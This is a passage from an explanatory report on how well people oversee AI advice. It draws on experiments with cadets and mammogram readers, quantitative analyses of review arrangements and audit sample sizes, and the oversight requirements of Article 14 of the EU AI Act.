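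Participants also did little better than guessing on their own, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right when guessing would give 2.5. For someone who is guessing, taking advice that is right half the time neither helps nor hurts. Reliance would have mattered more if the advice had usually been right, as it is with most systems that armed forces would choose to use.

People changed their answers after an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The researchers made those rounds harder by both hiding features and cutting the time, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of time limits alone.

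### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Members of the public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Share who were men | 43% | 72% |
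| Score for AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the advisor as extensively tested. Whether the advisor was an AI or a human made hardly any difference to them. Neither description had a significant effect on the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be a reason, though they say they can't prove it.

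A simpler explanation for the lower switching rate is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. People who are sure of their own answer have less reason to take someone else's, whatever they think of AI. Since the advice was right only half the time, a cadet who could identify most aircraft would have done best to ignore it. The experiment can't show whether cadets would also resist advice that is right 95% of the time, when resisting would usually be a mistake.

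Skill at the task does not explain their response to the testing description as easily. Outside the laboratory, it is sensible to consider how well a system has been tested. Doing so could not help in this experiment, because the advisor described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the other one.

The two groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were Americans who took part three years later, after AI chatbots had become common, and they earned a small course credit. They were future officers rather than serving ones, and nobody's life depended on their answers. A Patriot operator in 2003 faced a similar question with about as many seconds to answer it, but also had to consider what would happen if the object on the screen really was a missile.

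## Which working arrangements improve oversight, and how can it be tested?

Patriot crews had neither the time nor the information to catch their system's errors, and trying harder would not have given them either. An organisation can change working arrangements, such as when overseers see the advice, which cases they see and what they practise on. Most remedies that researchers have tested change how willing people are to override advice, but few make them much better at telling right advice from wrong, and many take time.

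### Answering before seeing the advice

A person who sees the advice first may look only where it points. Answer-first review is meant to prevent this. According to Kunar, the US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms.

In 2022, Kunar had 20 students search 1,000 mammograms with boxes marking possible cancers shown straight away, and 1,000 with the boxes shown only after they had answered. A tenth of the images contained a pasted-in cancer. As in the earlier experiments with novices, the boxes marked 60% of the cancers correctly and sometimes appeared in the wrong place. The students missed 21% of the cancers when they answered first and 29% when the boxes appeared straight away. The number of false alarms was about the same.

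Answering first helped most clearly on cancers with the box in the wrong place. On correctly marked cancers, it raised the students' miss rate from 6% to 11%, perhaps because they stuck with their first answer. Answer-first review therefore suits a weak aid better than a strong one. If the miss rates for each kind of box stayed the same, answering first would stop reducing overall misses once the aid correctly marked between 74% and 85% of the cancers. The exact point depends on whether the published averages weight the three kinds of box equally. Some current systems may already be more accurate than that.

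The second look added about half a second to the 1.3 seconds spent on the first. That is too short to search an image again, so the students were mostly deciding whether to believe the box. The delay can be much longer in other tasks. In Swaroop and colleagues' medicine puzzles, hurried people who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

People may also search carelessly the first time because they expect the software to catch what they miss. In an eye-tracking study that Kunar cites, people who knew the software would mark the image afterward looked at less of it on their first pass. Misses still fell in Kunar's own experiment, but it is unclear why. The students' sensitivity did not improve overall. They became more willing to report a cancer, which should have raised false alarms but did not.

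Making the advice optional worked badly in a separate experiment, where people answered and then chose whether to see the boxes. They asked for them on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, though they raised far fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Many participants were rushing, and Kunar discarded about 14% of the responses as implausibly fast or slow.

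### Warnings and the wording of advice

Warning people that the advisor can be wrong takes very little effort. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested how strong the warning has to be. They told 20 people that the computer's boxes greatly help to find cancers, and another 20 that a wrong box was likely to make them miss one. The two groups made about the same number of errors.

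In a second experiment, the researchers told one group to use the boxes and told the other to ignore them, saying they were often wrong. The second group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when it was on a healthy image. They missed no more correctly marked cancers than the first group, which suggests that they couldn't fully ignore the boxes even when they tried.

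Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson repeated it with cancers in 10% of images, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Cancers are far rarer than that in screening programmes, so a warning seems unlikely to reduce misses there, which are the errors that worry the programmes most. Neither experiment had a group with neutral instructions, so some of the difference may come from encouraging one group to trust the boxes. An organisation that has to tell its staff to ignore an advisor might do better not to use it.

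Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a short message beside the image. They split 152 students into four groups, and each group searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The advisor flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy images. Two groups saw a message only on flagged images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two saw a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on the unflagged ones.

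People missed the fewest cancers when a definite message appeared only on flagged images, and false alarms were about the same in all four groups. Showing a message on every image widened the gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers. A "Cancer Absent" message gives people a reason to stop searching that they don't have when no message appears.

The experiment had no group without an advisor, so it can't show whether any of the messages was better than no message. It is also hard to explain why, when only flagged images carried a message ("Cancer Likely"), people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. The safest conclusion is that an advisor that detects only some problems should not label a case as clear.

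### Combining judgments by formula

An organisation can also have the person and the AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers, and combine the two with a formula, instead of asking the person to judge the AI's advice. If their errors are independent and both possible answers were equally likely to begin with, the formula multiplies the person's odds by the AI's.

Suppose a person who feels sure about a pair of faces is right 74% of the time, as in Hua and colleagues' experiment, and the AI is right 92% of the time. The odds of being right are then about 2.8 to 1 for the person and 12 to 1 for the AI. When they disagree, the combined odds favour the AI by about 4 to 1. If the formula used only the AI's average accuracy, it would follow the AI every time, and the person's answer would never change the result.

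The person can improve the joint decisions if the AI reports how sure it is of each answer. If the AI is 60% sure about this pair, the odds on its answer are 1.5 to 1, and the combined odds favour the person by about 1.9 to 1. The formula therefore overrides the AI only when the AI is unsure and the person is not. Overseers find it hard to apply this rule by intuition.

In 2022, Mark Steyvers and colleagues applied a more elaborate model to labels that people and image classifiers had given to distorted photographs. Combining the two sets of labels could be more accurate than using either alone, even when one was better than the other, provided the difference in accuracy was small enough given the correlation between them. Including people's ratings of their own confidence improved the combination further. In face matching, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that combining one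 forensic examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. Hua and colleagues' participants, who saw the AI's advice and made their own choices, did much worse than the AI alone.

This arrangement takes as much human time as judging every case without an AI. It also needs a record of how often the person and the AI were right at each level of confidence, which goes out of date when the AI is replaced with a new version. The formula cannot use a person's reason for rejecting a particular answer, such as an identity document that contradicts a face match. If the AI is nearly always both right and sure, the formula will hardly ever use the person's answer, but the organisation will still pay for it.

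### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If an AI can roughly estimate when it is likely to be wrong, it can decide most cases alone and pass the rest to a person. Suppose an AI errs in 100 of 10,000 cases, and the 500 cases where its confidence is lowest contain 60 of those errors. The AI is wrong in 12% of those 500 cases, so a person's overrides improve accuracy there if the corrective override rate (h) is more than 7.3 times the detrimental one (f). If the person reviewed all 10,000 cases, h would have to be more than 99 times f.

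An overseer who corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the right answers would fix 30 errors in those 500 cases and introduce about 4, leaving 74 across all 10,000 cases. If the same overseer reviewed every case, 149 errors would remain. In this example, reviewing only the uncertain cases leaves about half as many errors and takes a twentieth of the time.

The arrangement fails if the AI's confidence predicts its errors poorly. If the 500 cases contained only 5 of the errors, as a random sample would, the required ratio would be 99 again. Cases that the AI is uncertain about may also be hard for people, which would lower h and raise f. In the example, the overseer stops helping once f in those cases reaches about 7%.

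When the AI decides the cases it is confident about alone, nobody sees the errors it makes in them. A random audit of those cases is the only way to learn whether there are 40 errors or 400. If the AI meets a kind of case that it wasn't trained on, it may be confidently wrong about many in a row.

### A second reader

A second person can catch what the first one missed, but the gain shrinks if both find the same cancers hard to spot. If two readers each miss 30% of cancers, the pair misses 9% when their misses are independent, but 21% when the second reader misses 70% of what the first one missed.

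The evidence is mixed on how often two people miss the same targets. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar describes experiments in which having two people check the same image did help, for reasons that depended on how they worked. Pairs who searched together in one room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while pairs who searched separately became more willing to report a cancer.

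Double reading doubles the number of readings, and it produces more false alarms if either reader alone can recall a patient. Screening programmes in Britain and Victoria, Australia, limit false alarms by sending disagreements to a further reader. An AI can replace one of the two readers, with disagreements still going to another person.

A second overseer adds less if they see the advisor's answer and the first overseer's approval, because the same wrong suggestion can lead both people to the same mistake. The second overseer should therefore judge the case before learning what the advisor or the first overseer concluded.

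### Practice on failures and planted cases

Practice on cases where something is wrong can make people more willing to report a problem. In the same 2007 work, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a search of 1,000 X-ray images, 2% of which contained a target, with ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. Participants got feedback on their answers only during the bursts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that participants then missed no more of the rare targets than they did when targets were common, but raised more false alarms.

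Later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer found that bursts of practice also improved sensitivity. Chen and Howe report that the effect wears off within a few dozen images, so the benefit of one practice session at the start of a shift would not last long.

Practice cases also have to resemble the failures people will meet. In one of Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, adding frequent decoys helped people find rare targets of the same category, such as a rare tool when other tools were common. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Overseers who practise on obvious errors may learn to catch only those.

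Airports give screeners practice throughout the working day. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener flags it. These sentinel cases keep threats from seeming too rare, give screeners feedback and let managers measure how many threats each screener catches. Employers could also pay screeners a bonus for catching the fake ones.

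Chen and Howe hoped that sentinels could replace double reading of mammograms. Having one person read each image instead of two frees time for reading planted images, which they called catch trials. Their experiments used images of which 4% contained a target. In one arrangement, pairs of students searched the images, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one student searched each image, and the researchers added about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones, which raised the share with a target to 44%. The students knew about the planted images and were told whether they had judged them correctly. Reviewers then checked the real images that the student had flagged.

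The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with the letter T as the target and then with blurred ovals that looked more like tumours. In both experiments, the students with planted images probably found more targets but also raised more false alarms. With the ovals, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not improve. With the letters, the researchers found weak evidence of better sensitivity, but the students with planted images took much longer to decide that nothing was there (22.8 seconds, against 13.5 for the other students).

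Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a trial in a clinic. Their participants were mostly students searching simulated images, so radiologists might do better, but Chen and Howe saw no particular reason to expect it. The results suggest that planted images can replace a second reader if finding more cancers is worth many more false alarms.

Planted wrong advice could have the same side effect on people who oversee an AI. Suppose an overseer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and the advisor errs in 1% of 10,000 cases. With the criterion that minimises total errors, the overseer fixes about 10 of the 100 errors and mistakenly overrides correct advice about 5 times. If planted cases make the error rate seem to be 20% and the overseer adopts the criterion suited to that rate, they fix about 62 errors but make about 448 mistaken overrides. Planting cases is then worthwhile only if an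 uncaught error is more than about eight times as harmful as a mistaken override.

### Periods of work without the advisor

Working without the advisor for a while gives people practice and a reason to look at the evidence again. In a 1996 experiment with the flight simulation described earlier, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants temporarily go back to monitoring the gauges themselves. When the automated system took over again, those participants caught more of its failures.

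The drawback is that people working alone may make more errors than the AI. Suppose the AI errs in 1% of cases and the person in 5%. If the person handles 500 of 10,000 cases without the AI, they make 25 errors where the AI would have made 5. The AI makes 95 errors in the other 9,500 cases, so this practice has to raise the share of those errors that the person corrects by about 21 percentage points to offset the 20 extra errors.

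Answer-first review of those 500 cases would provide much the same practice at a lower risk, because the person still sees the AI's answer before making a final decision. It would also show how well people do alone. Either version needs enough cases to maintain a skill, and nobody knows how many that is. The two colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether a few months of working with an AI causes any loss of skill.

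### How to test an arrangement

A useful test compares the person alone, the AI alone and the pair on the same cases. The right answers have to come from an independent source, such as a biopsy or a later arrest, since overseers who made the same mistake as the AI would otherwise count as correct. People should also work at their normal speed with the real display.

The advice in the test should range from excellent to badly misleading, because an average can hide serious harm in a few cases, as it would have in the nurse experiment. But a test with many more errors than real use makes overseers look more useful than they are. Suppose that 30% of the advice in a test is wrong, and that overseers correct half of the wrong advice and replace 2% of the right advice with wrong answers. Overseer and AI together then err in 16.4% of cases, compared with 30% for the AI alone. If the AI errs in only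 1% of real cases and overseers behave the same way, the two together err in about 2.5%, more than twice as often as the AI alone.

The remedy is to report h and f separately and use them to calculate the pair's error rate at the advisor's real error rate. The measured h is probably still too optimistic, because people who rarely see an error tend to check less. A test in which errors are nearly as rare as in practice would measure their behaviour better but would need far more cases.

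Reporting both rates also distinguishes arrangements that have the same overall accuracy. Suppose two clinics receive the same advice. If staff at one accept all of it, and staff at the other correct 60 errors but introduce 60 new ones, both clinics end with the same number of errors. The second does less harm if uncaught errors are worse than mistaken overrides.

### How many cases a test needs

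An auditor who checks k cases at random and finds no errors still doesn't know that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of a clean audit is (1 − q)^k. The highest rate that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − q)^k = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/k

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After k clean audits, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/k.

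| Limit on the error rate | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

An advisor that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half of a 0.1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 audited cases. An auditor can allow for one error by checking about 4,700 cases, or for two by checking about 6,300. The result applies only to the version of the AI that was tested and to cases like the ones in the sample.

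Showing that an overseer improves on a good advisor takes even more cases. Their decisions differ only where the overseer overrides the advisor, so the test is whether the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce, by more than chance would explain. The careful overseer in the first worked example corrected 50 errors in 10,000 cases and introduced about 40, a difference that could easily be chance. A test would need roughly 70,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a net reduction of 10 errors per 10,000 cases.

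Planting errors reduces the number of cases needed to measure h. If overseers correct half of 100 pieces of wrong advice, the true rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. An advisor that errs in 0.1% of cases would take about 100,000 cases to produce 100 errors naturally. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so an organisation should compare the two whenever it finds a natural error. It also needs a separate sample of right advice to measure f. To be 95% confident that f is below 0.5%, it would have to see about 600 pieces of right advice with no mistaken overrides.

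### What Article 14 requires

Testing of this kind will soon matter for legal reasons too. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the risk of automation bias.

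With face recognition and other systems that identify people at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border control, migration and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, credit decisions, law enforcement and border control. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that both dates are fixed, so late technical standards will not delay them further.

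A system already in use by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't say how many errors an overseer must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. Its wider criticism is that the Act focuses on developers and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. The experiments on warnings support this criticism. People who knew that a wrong box could make them miss a cancer made as many errors as people who had heard only praise for the boxes.

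*Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes a more demanding standard, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This fits Article 14's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The table suggests what evidence would show that overseers can do what Article 14 lists.

| Overseers must be able to | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
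|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | A user manual | Error rates for each type of case, with the number of cases audited |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A record that staff attended training | How much wrong advice trained staff correct at normal speed, and how much right advice they spoil |
| Interpret the output | A screen that explains each answer | A test of whether staff know how often a given score is wrong |
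| Override the system | A button that rejects the advice | Records of how often staff override, how often they are right and how long they have for each case |
| Stop the system | A stop button | Timed drills |

Some of this evidence has to come from the organisation that uses the system, because the developer doesn't control that organisation's staffing or queues. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations must ensure that the people who oversee a high-risk system are competent to do so.

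Developers may lack evidence too. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for companies that build hiring software. They found that companies building on another firm's language model may not be able to get the technical information needed to answer the questions. These companies can still measure how often the finished system errs and how often recruiters notice, since neither test requires knowing how the model works.
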